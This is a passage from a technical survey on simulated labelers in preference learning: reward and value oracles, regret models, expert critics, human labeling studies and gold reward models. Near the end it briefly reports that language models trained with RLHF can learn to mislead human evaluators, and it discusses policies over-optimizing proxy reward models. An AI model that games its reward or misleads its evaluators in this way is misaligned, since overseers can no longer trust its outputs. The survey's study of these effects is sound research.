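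As a partial remedy, they extended segments past the end of the task with steps that earn zero reward. These steps give the learner a fixed reference point for zero, and adding them moved the learned advantage of the best action closer to zero in their grid worlds.

Hejna and colleagues removed the constant. In the type of reinforcement learning they use, which also rewards an agent for varied behavior, the optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy chooses the action. They therefore fit a policy directly to the labels, with no reward model. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, no constant can be added to their logarithms. With one label for every two segments, their method beat the earlier methods they tested on five of the six robot-arm tasks, including one that learned a reward from the same labels as if they reflected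 returns. The comparison favors the new method because the labels came from the regret formula that it assumes.

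## How expert values are estimated, and what can go wrong

A value oracle requires an agent that is good at the task, which researchers train with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The value oracle therefore depends on the same hidden function as the reward oracle, but adds an estimation step. It also requires a task that existing methods can already solve. A good expert may be hard to train for games like Enduro, where an agent trained on the true reward had trouble making initial progress in 2017.

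Training the expert usually produces the value estimates too. In actor-critic methods, one neural network (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) learns to predict the return. Training pushes the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. The temporal-difference (TD) error is this target minus the estimate. Suppose a critic in the corridor estimates the value of cell 2 as −2 and the Q value of stepping there from cell 3 as −3.5. The step has a reward of −1, so the TD error is −1 − 2 + 3.5 = 0.5.

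A critic learns only from the states in its training data. An expert behaves well for much of its training, but a labeler often has to judge clumsy behavior, so its value estimates can be least accurate in the states where the labels depend on them most.

### Averaging four experts

Metz and colleagues trained five agents per task with different random seeds and kept the best four. Some critics slightly overestimated or underestimated returns, so the researchers averaged the optimality gaps from all four.

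If a critic overestimates every state by the same amount $c$, the labels don't change. The error raises the gap of every $H$-step segment by $c(1-\gamma^H)$, which cancels when the oracle compares two segments of equal length. Only errors that vary from state to state can change a label. Averaging four critics halves such errors if they are independent, but it doesn't remove errors that the critics share. For example, if all four agents learned early not to fall, all four critics may give inaccurate values for a robot lying on its back.

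Averaging also changes the standard by which segments are judged, because the mean of four value functions is the value of picking one of the four experts at random and following it from then on. On HalfCheetah the four experts were about equally good, with scores from 5,095 to 5,550. On Walker2d they ranged from 3,717 to 5,860, so the average expert was much weaker than the best one. By the shaping theorem, using the average still preserves the best policy, because any function of the state can serve as the potential. But the average may rank a particular pair of segments differently than the best expert's value function would.

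On simple tasks, Metz and colleagues found that the four estimates were close together and that the averaged gaps followed the true returns more closely than single gaps did. They suggest using more experts for complex tasks, where the estimates varied more.

The discount factor also matters. The experts for the three highway-driving tasks used $\gamma = 0.8$, which gives the end value a weight of only 0.001 after 30 steps, so the gap barely depends on whether the car ends up on an open road or behind a stopped truck. For Swimmer, with $\gamma = 0.9999$, the end value keeps more than 99% of its weight after 50 steps.

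### Why the main experiments use the true reward

Metz and colleagues put this method in an appendix and used the true reward to generate feedback for their main experiments. Their published pseudocode still averages the experts' values at the start and end of each segment, but it computes the ratings and comparisons from the rewards alone.

In the MuJoCo results, the gap came very close to the negative return, apparently because the simulator's walking and running tasks have no natural end and the critics barely distinguished one ordinary state from another. Six of the ten tasks in the main experiments were of this kind. On those tasks, the value oracle would have given almost the same labels as the reward oracle, with some estimation error added.

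Metz and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their method is that different kinds of feedback can favor different behavior. Their ratings and comparisons follow the true reward, while their demonstrations and corrections come from experts that may not be optimal. If the ratings had also come from the experts' values, all the feedback would have followed similar standards.

The value oracle is more useful when rewards are sparse, as in many Atari games, but the main experiments included none of those games. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted 5,000 samples from a task in which a robot arm picks an object out of a bin. The true reward came mainly when the robot completed the task, while regret was spread more evenly over the time steps. A reward oracle would therefore have little basis for comparing two early segments of this task.

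Sparse rewards also make the expert itself harder to train. The value oracle is therefore most useful for tasks where the reward is rare but an agent can still learn from it, perhaps with a lot of practice or help from demonstrations.

### Four formulas that should agree

Hejna and colleagues took more care over value estimates in their work on Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which fits a policy directly to regret labels. They first made the goal position visible in their six robot-arm tasks, which they found necessary for good regret labels. The standard versions hide this position, and earlier preference studies varied it without revealing it. The same action in the same visible state could then earn different rewards, and a critic could at best learn their average.

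They trained the expert with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that also rewards the agent for varied behavior. Before training, they loaded all the recordings they planned to label into the expert's memory, which they made large enough that new experience never overwrote the recordings. This kept the critic's TD error low on the segments it would later judge.

They then compared four ways to estimate the negative regret of a segment:

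- *Start value, rewards and end value:* the optimality gap with its sign reversed.
- *Q minus V:* the expert's estimated advantage at each step, added up.
- *Action probabilities:* the logarithm of the probability that the expert would have chosen each action, multiplied by a constant and added up.
- *Rollouts:* values estimated by letting the expert continue from states in the segment.

The four are equivalent in theory for an optimal expert in a deterministic task, but they disagreed in practice. The difference between the first two is exactly the discounted sum of the TD errors along the segment. Without discounting, a TD error of 0.1 with the same sign at each of 64 steps adds up to 6.4.

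Hejna and colleagues chose the first formula, so their labels used the true rewards in each segment as well as the expert's Q function and policy. They found that this formula lowered the variance. It uses only two value estimates per segment, while adding up Q minus V over 64 steps uses 128. If the estimates had independent errors of the same size, the total error would be about 1.4 times a single error with the first formula and 11.3 times with the second. Errors in neighboring states are usually related, so the real difference is probably smaller.

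Each of the two values is the average of the critic's Q estimates over 64 actions sampled from the expert's policy. SAC's value function also includes a bonus for varied behavior in the current state, which this average leaves out. With the first formula, the omission only alters the potential, so it can't change which policy is best.

They also chose the first formula because it usually agreed best with the other three. Agreement is weaker evidence than a direct test of accuracy, since three of the formulas depend on the same trained networks and can share those networks' errors. A direct test would need a task whose optimal values are known exactly, such as a small grid world.

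### Checking only the expert's actions

An oracle can also ignore values and count how often the agent did what the expert would have done. Metz and colleagues rejected this simpler idea. Suppose the goal is two cells right and two cells up, each move gives a reward of -1, and the expert always goes right first.

| Agent's four moves | Moves that match the expert's | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up, right, right (reaches the goal) | 2 of 4 | 0 |
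| Right, right, up, stand still (stops one cell short) | 3 of 4 | 1 |

The agreement oracle prefers the agent that failed to arrive, while the value oracle prefers the other one because going up first is just as good. Counting matches also penalizes every departure from the expert's choice equally, whether the agent takes a harmless detour or drives off a cliff. If actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, exact matches almost never occur, so the researcher has to decide how close an action must be to count as a match.

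### Labels from action probabilities

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, used the expert's action probabilities, one of the formulas that Hejna and colleagues had tried and not chosen. They relied on the same relation as CPL, which holds for an optimal policy in the type of reinforcement learning that SAC uses:

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = A^*(s,a)/\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the agent values variety. Adding up these logarithms over a segment gives its total advantage on a different scale, and the labeler needs neither a critic nor the true rewards.

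A trained policy matches this formula only approximately. SAC policies for continuous actions usually use a single bell curve, which can't represent two separate actions that are equally good. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, steering −1 and +1 should have equal probability. But under a bell curve centered on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log probability of −1 is 8 lower than that of +1. The labels would then penalize passing on the left in almost the same way as an agreement oracle would.

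Even an exact policy would sometimes favor one behavior over another when the agent made no mistake in either. Where only one action works, the expert takes it with a probability of nearly 1, so its log probability is about 0. Where two actions work equally well, each has a probability of 1/2 and a log probability of −0.69. Over 64 steps, that difference adds up to 44. This ranking is correct under SAC's objective, which rewards variety, but the true reward doesn't measure variety.

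The experts in *PAWS* were also imperfect. Taranovic and colleagues trained one agent per task and used the best of four versions saved during training as the labeler. On the robot-arm tasks, the labeler's success rate ranged from 80% for pulling a lever to 100% for opening a door. This version also produced a quarter of the recorded behavior, so it labeled some of its own attempts. Its failed attempts to pull the lever could still score well, because they consisted of actions it was likely to choose.

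The labels were still informative. With 500 comparisons per task, Taranovic and colleagues' method succeeded 78% of the time on average over ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 57% for plain imitation of the recordings. They did not train agents on labels from another formula, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the choice of formula hurt performance.

Ten people outside the research team also labeled 50 pairs each on two of the tasks. The paper's method again performed best. With the simpler of its two networks, its success rate fell from 82% to 56% on pressing a button and rose from 65% to 86% on opening a door. Plain imitation changed by similar amounts, from 69% to 45% and from 48% to 74%. The recorded segments therefore probably differed between the two experiments, so we can't attribute the changes to the human labels.

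### Who carries on after the segment

All these labels measure an action against what an expert would do next. Cho and colleagues argue that this differs from the regret of the agent that acted, whose negative they define as $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the segment. The optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, instead assumes that an optimal policy takes over after the action.

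Optimal advantage and negative regret differ for the coin-tossing agent in the corridor. When it steps toward the goal from cell 3, the optimal advantage is 0 because the step is optimal. The agent's own Q value for that step is −5, because it wastes two moves on average over the rest of the way. The optimal value of cell 3 is −3, so the negative regret is −5 − (−3) = −2.

Summing this second quantity over a segment counts some of the waste more than once. If the same agent steps from cell 4 to cell 3 and then to cell 2, the two steps have negative regrets of −3 and −2, which total −5, but after choosing the first step the agent expected to waste only three moves. Unlike in the optimality gap, the values in the middle of the segment don't cancel.

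To avoid what they call likelihood mismatch, Cho and colleagues tell the learner which policy produced each segment. Suppose a skilled driver and a clumsy one both recorded trips, and the quickest route crosses a narrow bridge that the clumsy driver tends to fall off. If the labels reflect how each driver would have fared, they favor the bridge in the skilled driver's recordings and the detour in the clumsy driver's. A learner that assumes one optimal driver made all the recordings has to treat the conflict as random.

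A value oracle that uses one expert avoids the conflict because it assumes the same expert takes over after every segment. Human labels depend heavily on whether people imagine the agent in the segment or a competent one continuing afterward.

### New labels, new ranking

Cho and colleagues largely followed the labeling procedure of Hejna and colleagues on the same six robot-arm tasks. They trained an expert that always succeeded and estimated regret from its critic. But they did not load the recordings into the expert's memory first, and they warn that this may make their labels noisier. They used the same labels for every method they compared.

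The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks. "Mixed" recordings came from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The middle column gives results for a method that learns a reward from the labels as if they reflected returns.

| Recordings | Comparisons | CPL | Reward learned from the labels | Method of Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level of skill | Every pair of segments | 51% | 63% | 68% |
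| One level of skill | One per segment | 51% | 69% | 72% |
| Mixed | Every pair of segments | 34% | 52% | 57% |
| Mixed | One per segment | 40% | 58% | 66% |

In the original study, CPL beat the reward-learning method on five of the six tasks when there were few comparisons per segment. In the comparable row of the table, the second, it lost on all six. Cho and colleagues also did not cut their recordings short, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Taranovic and colleagues, who used action probabilities and other recordings, also found the reward-learning method ahead, with an average of 71% to CPL's 68% with 500 comparisons. A ranking of methods based on one group's value oracle may therefore not hold for another group's, even when both experts solve the task every time.

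The new method did best on average in all four rows, but the reason is less clear. The labels seem to have come from the expert's critic alone, in which case they don't depend on what the recorded agent would have done next. The method also moves the learned policy toward the policies that produced preferred segments and away from those that produced rejected ones. This would help even without a likelihood mismatch, because segments from a better policy are usually preferred more often.

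When the policies that produced the recordings were unknown, Cho and colleagues assumed that each segment came from a policy that always takes exactly the recorded actions. This assumption did little harm when all the policies were equally skilled, but considerably more when their skill levels were mixed.

### When the learner takes advantages for rewards

Even with good value labels, a learner can go wrong if it treats the advantages behind them as rewards. Knox and colleagues showed that exact advantages are harmless as rewards, whatever the discount factor. Learned advantages can cause problems because the comparisons leave a constant undetermined. The table shows the effect of such a constant in the corridor, where the exact advantages are 0 for a step toward the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away.

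| Constant added by mistake | Toward the goal | Stand still | Away | What the trained agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Walks to the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Never enters the goal |

With the larger constant, the agent can collect an average of 0.5 per move forever by standing still or pacing back and forth. With the smaller one, every way of returning to the same cell loses reward, so the agent goes to the goal. A negative constant is harmless here, but if a fall ends the task, a walking robot could learn to fall over because every further step would reduce its total reward.

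An agent that picks the action with the highest number in each state is safe in both rows and needs no reinforcement learning. Subtracting each state's highest number from all the numbers in that state also works. With this correction, Knox and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of agent in 90 grid worlds, but they advise against the correction because nobody can be sure that the labels reflect regret. If the labels reflect returns, the learner may correctly infer a reward of −1 for every action in the corridor. The subtraction turns all of these rewards into 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to walk to the goal.

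Making every episode the same length removes the problem of the constant. Taranovic and colleagues ran every episode of their walking and running tasks for 250 steps, even if the robot fell.

Taranovic and colleagues also point out a problem that remains even when all segments have the same length. Comparisons constrain a segment's total advantage, but many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the labels equally well. Most learners nevertheless use the estimates for individual steps. Taranovic and colleagues instead gave every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total. With 500 comparisons and the simpler of their two networks, this raised the average success rate from 67% to 78%. They chose recordings in which the quality of behavior changes slowly, which favors this approach. If a segment contained one terrible action among 63 good ones, the terrible action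 would get the same weight as the others.

### How much an expert's values can help

Some theorists have studied a more generous setting, in which the learner can ask for the expert's Q value for a state and action. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) considers a learner that searches for the best policy within a given class, such as all the policies a particular neural network can represent. If the class contains the expert's policy, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the length of the task and the logarithm of the number of policies. If it doesn't, the learner may need an amount of data at least proportional to the class's "spanning capacity", which is roughly the number of different situations its policies can lead to and can be very large. Learners without an expert have the same kind of limit.

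The expert's values can be less useful when the expert sees something the learner can't. For example, a hallway branches left and right, and the goal is five steps down one of the branches. The expert can see which one, but the learner has to use a move to read a sign. By the expert's values, reading the sign has an advantage of −1, because the expert already knows where the goal is. A first step into a random branch has an advantage of 0 if the branch is correct and −2 if it is wrong, which also averages −1. The two choices therefore look equally good, but a wrong guess can add ten moves if the learner notices the mistake only at the far end.

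*PAWS* and CPL trained their policies on the same kind of state information that the labeling expert used, at least in the experiments without camera images. A learner that gets less information than its labeler, or has a much smaller network, is closer to Li's unfavorable case. The limit also applies to comparisons, because a learner that can query the expert's values and observe the rewards could compute the value oracle's answers.

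*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves a related limit, concerning computing time, for learners that have both the true reward and the expert's Q values but can't represent the expert's policy. It also gives an algorithm that uses data efficiently in this situation.

There are also cases in which value feedback clearly helps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) constructs a two-step task with a state in which half of the actions earn a reward and the others earn nothing. A learner that observes the expert's advantages can pick an action with an advantage of 0 and lose nothing, while the paper proves lower bounds for learners without such feedback. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) calculates how many queries to the expert are enough for one value-based algorithm. Up to logarithmic factors, the number is

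$$\frac{H^3 Q_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{N}}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $Q_{\max}$ is a bound on the values, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss, $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of value functions. Halving the tolerated loss takes about four times as many queries. Doubling the length of the task takes about eight times as many, or more if the values grow with it.

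### The two sources side by side

| | Reward oracle | Value oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | The true reward at each step | A trained expert's values, and the true rewards as well if it uses the gap |
| Dependence on an expert | None | Labels can change with the expert, its training data and the formula |
| Sparse rewards | Most segments tie | Can rank segments that contain no reward, provided someone can train an expert |
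| Luck | Counts lucky outcomes within the segment | The gap counts them too, but expected regret leaves them out |
| Novel solutions | Credits them once they earn reward within the segment | The gap credits them if the expert values the states they lead to, while action probabilities tend to penalize them |
| Computing cost | One addition per step | About 100,000 to 2 million training steps per expert in the studies by Metz and Taranovic and their colleagues, then a little computation per segment |

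## Whether people judge by reward or by regret

A value oracle takes more work than a reward oracle and can inherit its expert's mistakes. One reason to use one anyway would be that people judge clips the same way. In the few experiments that have tested this, people's unprompted choices fit regret better than segment return, mostly because people care about where a clip ends. Instructions can shift their choices toward either rule.

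### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested their regret model on people in the 2022 paper that proposed it. Subjects from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how a delivery van drove on a 10 by 10 grid. The reward for each move is −1 on ordinary road or −2 on brick, plus 1 if the cell has a coin and minus 1 if it has a roadblock. A run ends with +50 if the van reaches its destination or −50 if it hits a sheep. Moves are deterministic, and coins stay in place after the van passes over them. At best, a coin cancels the penalty for moving.

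The researchers first taught the subjects this reward function. They presented the rewards as dollars, told the subjects that the goal was to make the most money, and had them drive on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. The subjects then drove two runs on the test map and compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. For each pair, they could choose either clip, call the two the same, or answer "can't tell". The researchers dropped the pairs that subjects marked "can't tell".

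Of 143 people, 58 did poorly on a comprehension quiz, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Knox and colleagues removed the data from both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

Suppose two clips start ten moves from the destination, and the best possible result from there is 50 − 9 = 41. In one clip, the van drives three cells closer. In the other, it backs away onto a pair of cells with coins and stays on them.

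| Van | Reward in the clip | Best possible result from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives toward the destination | −3 | 44 | 0 |
| Stays on the coins | 0 | 40 | 1 |

The reward oracle prefers the van on the coins, and the value oracle prefers the one that gets closer. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which the two rules disagree.

### How well each rule predicted the choices

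Knox and colleagues gave each model the true reward function, fitted a scale for it, and measured the model's cross-entropy loss on choices not used in the fitting. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answers people chose.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Segment return | 0.620 | 54% |
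| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, return and end value, each with its own weight | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than return did, but none of the models predicted them well. Ties explain some of the poor fit, because each tie adds at least 0.693 to the loss whatever the model predicts. Careless answers apparently don't explain it. Knox and colleagues also tried assuming that people answer at random some of the time, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a rate of 10%, but fitting this rate to the data improved none of the models.

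They also looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in return, so that return alone could not explain people's choices. Within these pairs, the change in value from start to end still had a correlation of 0.3 or more with those choices.

#### End value and start value

The model in the last row of the table shows which part of regret matters. These are its weights, rescaled so that return has a weight of 1:

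| | Start value | Segment return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure segment return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pure regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People counted the end value almost as much as the reward in the clip, and the start value about half as much. The end value received 64% of the total weight on the two state values, and the start value received 36%.

Before rescaling, the weights were −0.18 for start value, 0.34 for reward and 0.32 for end value. With these weights, the model predicts that if two clips differ only by $4 of reward, people choose the better one 80% of the time. If the clips differ only by $4 of end value, people choose the better one 78% of the time. If they differ only by $4 of start value, people choose the one where the van started in the worse position 67% of the time. People give a driver some credit for a bad start, but less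 than they would if they followed the regret formula.

These are shares of the weight, not of the improvement in prediction. Dividing up the improvement would also require the loss of a model that uses return and end value but ignores start value. Knox and colleagues used such a model only to learn reward functions from the choices, and the regret model did as well or better with every amount of data tested.

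### Policies learned from the choices

A model that predicts choices better should also recover a better reward function. Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 preferences into smaller sets, learned a reward from each set under each model, and computed the best policy for that reward. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

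With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and regret usually scored slightly higher. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often, though the difference in scores was not statistically significant for the smallest sets.

The difference was much larger when the researchers left out pairs in which one clip reached the end of the run early, which they had added later to help the return model. Without these pairs, the return model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. The return model did so badly because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the constant added to the reward at each step, and in this task that constant can keep the van driving forever. This has little to do with how people judge, so the predictions of people's choices are better evidence about human judgment than the learned policies.

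### Doubts about the delivery study

The regret model assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior. Knox and colleagues designed their task to test this assumption severely, making bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to find from most cells. Regret still predicted people's choices better than reward did. However, they had excluded 93 people who showed a poor grasp of the task or little attention, so those who remained were probably better than average at finding good routes. Knox and colleagues expect the assumption to hold less well when labelers have less expertise.

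People may give the start value little weight because they take the starting position as given, or because they pay more attention to what they saw last. Limited planning doesn't easily explain the low weight, since finding the best route from the first cell is about as hard as finding it from the last.

The subjects also learned the reward function before they judged anything. The researchers had to teach them one because they could not have computed return or regret for a reward function known only to the subject. But they also told subjects to make the most money overall and had them drive whole runs, which may have drawn attention to where the van was heading. Christiano and colleagues had instead told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip.

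The task also makes the rules easier to tell apart. Three moves rarely cost more than a few dollars, while the destination is worth 50, so the total depends mostly on what happens after the clip. The subjects could see the destination on the map and estimate the distance by eye. A video of a running robot doesn't show what lies ahead in this way, and on those tasks the two oracles give nearly the same labels anyway.

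### Moving people toward one rule

Several of the same researchers later asked whether they could change which rule people follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, assigned people at random to a group steered toward return, a group steered toward regret, or a control group. All the groups learned the same rewards. The researchers tried three kinds of influence:

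- *Showing the number.* While comparing two clips, people saw either each clip's return or its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use it.
- *Training.* People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practiced on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then labeled 50 new pairs.
- *Changing the question.* The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

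In a variant of the training experiment, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then labeled clips from a space game that had different rewards. The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered toward that rule.

| Influence | People per group | Matches return | Matches regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
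| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All six increases were statistically significant. Showing people a number moved them about as far toward return as toward regret. The other methods moved people much further toward return than toward regret, partly because the control groups already leaned toward regret, which left less room for an increase in that direction.

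The effect of training is hard to separate from people simply following instructions. After the training, the researchers asked the return group which path had the highest "score so far", and so told them which rule to use. They also excluded people who failed the comprehension checks, which removed 9 of 19 people from the return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

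#### What the control groups add

The control groups repeat the 2022 comparison. The one that saw no numbers is so similar to the 2022 study in procedure and size that the two may share some data. In the other three, regret matched people's answers 13 to 15 percentage points more often than return did, including in the new game.

These three groups confirm only part of the regret model, because both clips in a pair began in the same state. The start value canceled out, so ranking the clips by regret meant ranking them by return plus end value. People in the regret training learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which leaves out the start value. The evidence that people take the starting position into account still comes mainly from the first study.

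People also seemed to find regret more sensible than return as a rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in return rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2 on average, and those trained in regret at 6.3. In the new game, the ratings were 4.8 and 6.6, but the regret group found it harder to concentrate and rated its own skill at the calculation lower. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired people. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

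#### Two rules from the same rewards

The groups came from the same pool of people and learned the same dollar values, but one group's labels followed return and another's followed regret. People who know what is good and bad in a task still have to decide what makes one clip "better" than another, and the instructions influence that decision. So neither oracle imitates people in general. The reward oracle imitates people reasonably well when they have been told to count only what happens in the clip. An oracle that includes the end value is closer to people asked a neutral question, at least on these grids.

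Researchers can also choose the preference model that suits their algorithm and then ask people for labels that fit it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend this, and in most of their experiments, labels collected this way led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. Training people to follow return was an exception. Their labels matched the return model better, but the rewards learned from them under that model were worse. The researchers had chosen clips at random this time, so few pairs contained the early endings that the model needs. Adding 50 such pairs with computed labels improved the results.

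#### Decisions or outcomes

Expected regret leaves out luck and the optimality gap includes it, so the two differ only when outcomes are uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added tunnels that send the van to a random other tunnel, at no cost. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close, but either decision can turn out well or badly.

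In the control group of ten people, answers matched the gap on 68% of pairs and expected regret on 66%, which is too close to tell which one people use. Asking which path reflects better decision-making lowered the match with regret to 61%. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers meant to favor the gap, raised the match with the gap only to 69%. Neither change was significant, but when measured by the likelihood of the answers, the second question moved people significantly toward regret. It is still unclear, then, whether a simulated labeler should give credit for luck.

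### Praise that depends on the agent's record

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one, but people who train an agent step by step seem to compare it with its own past behavior. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, people set a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

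The dog ignored the feedback and followed a script. In a "bad" run it walked straight through the green cells, in an "alright" run it took a detour around them, and in a "good" run it took the shortest permitted route. The first two runs differed between groups, but the third and last was "alright" for everyone.

| First two runs | Last run | Average feedback on the first step of the last run |
|---|---|---|
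| Bad | Alright | 9.8 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it was not. Earlier studies had found that trainers praise an agent less as it gets better, but tiredness could explain that. It can't explain this result, because all three groups had watched the same number of runs.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage under the agent's current policy. In the corridor, people would therefore praise the coin-tossing agent for a step toward the goal but not praise the optimal agent for the same step. The dog experiment only partly fits this formula. A steady dog's usual step should score zero, but it scored −18.3. A dog that had become worse should score lower than a steady one, but the two did not differ significantly. People may have rewarded improvement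 while also punishing a dog that still took the long way round.

These results do not carry over directly to comparisons of clips. Someone who compares two actions from the same state can ignore how good the agent usually is, because the agent's state value appears in both advantages and cancels:

$$A_\pi(s,a^1) - A_\pi(s,a^2) = Q_\pi(s,a^1) - Q_\pi(s,a^2).$$

In the corridor, a step toward the goal is better than standing still under either policy, though it deserves praise under only one of them. People who label clips also may not know whether the behavior they see is an improvement. The labeler's idea of what the agent will do next affects both $Q$ values and doesn't cancel.

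### What people expect the agent to do next

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build a model of clip comparisons on this idea. They keep the form of the regret model but replace the best policy with the policy $\pi$ that the labeler believes the agent will follow after training:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Big(-\alpha\Big[\sum_{\sigma^1}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma^2}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)},$$

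where $\alpha$ sets how consistent the labeler is. If the labeler expects perfect behavior, this is the regret model.

One of their examples is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Suppose the short road gives a reward of -5, the long road gives -10, and a fall adds another -100. A labeler who judges by regret should prefer the cliff road, because an optimal driver never falls. A labeler who understands the reward just as well but thinks the trained car will fall more than 5% of the time should prefer the long road.

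Dandekar and colleagues changed what human labelers believed about the agent's abilities, and the labelers' preferences changed significantly. This supports the idea that beliefs matter, but it doesn't establish that people compute advantages under the imagined policy, a calculation that would be hard on most tasks.

*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between return and regret. It assumes only that people understand what follows from the policy they are watching, which they can partly learn from the clips. They don't need to know the best policy. The people in the dog experiment had this kind of knowledge because they had seen the dog's earlier runs. But MacGlashan and colleagues left open how people form a picture of an agent's policy and how far that picture differs from the real policy.

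People can also be wrong about what the agent has already done, as with the hidden installation errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes treating a person's feedback as a judgment of the behavior they believe they saw. It describes that behavior by how strongly they think certain features are present.

These models raise the question of which expert's values a value oracle should use. Dandekar and colleagues define the labeler's ideal belief about the agent's behavior as the one whose labels produce the best trained agent. With unlimited error-free labels and an agent that can learn any policy, the labeler should assume optimal behavior. With few labels or a limited agent, labels based on that assumption can favor the cliff road for a car that will fall off it. In their simulations, the agent usually did best when the labeler's belief was closest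 to the ideal, and assuming optimal behavior was often worse. A value oracle built on a weaker expert may therefore give more useful labels than one built on the best expert available.

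## Learned reward models as stand-ins for people in language-model research

A simulated robot comes with a program that computes its reward, but no program can compute how good a poem or a piece of advice is. Researchers who want to simulate human preferences about text therefore train a reward model on human comparisons, treat its scores as the true reward, and have this "gold reward model" label new pairs in place of people.

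A computer can check some text, such as code that must pass a set of tests, but a reward based on such checks is a poor substitute for a person. In an experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers rewarded a language model only for correct answers or working programs. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, people often marked answers "unsure" because the training had not improved the model's explanations.

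### How a gold model replaces the human

A typical experiment goes through these steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Researchers fit a large reward model to these answers and then freeze it. This is the gold model.
3. The language model under study, which is the policy here, writes two responses to each new prompt.
4. The gold model labels each pair, either by always preferring the response with the higher score or by choosing at random according to the Bradley–Terry model.
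5. Researchers fit a second reward model, usually smaller, to these labels. They call it the proxy.
6. They train the policy to get high scores from the proxy, and use the gold model to measure how good the policy has become.

People take part only in the first step. The method is cheap, and many researchers don't train the gold model themselves. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward, citing the high cost of human feedback.

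A gold model's scores are estimates and can be wrong, whereas the built-in reward in a robotics task is true by definition. Suppose people prefer a longer answer only when the extra detail is useful, but the gold model gives almost any longer answer a higher score. In the experiment, a learner that copied this mistake would do perfectly, while one that learned what people want would appear to make errors.

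*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. A gold model fitted to such answers still produces a definite ranking, which may not reflect what people prefer.

### A gold score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model to measure how far a policy can be pushed toward high proxy scores before its quality drops (over-optimization). This measurement takes far more labels than they could afford to buy from people. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs without random errors. The proxy models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

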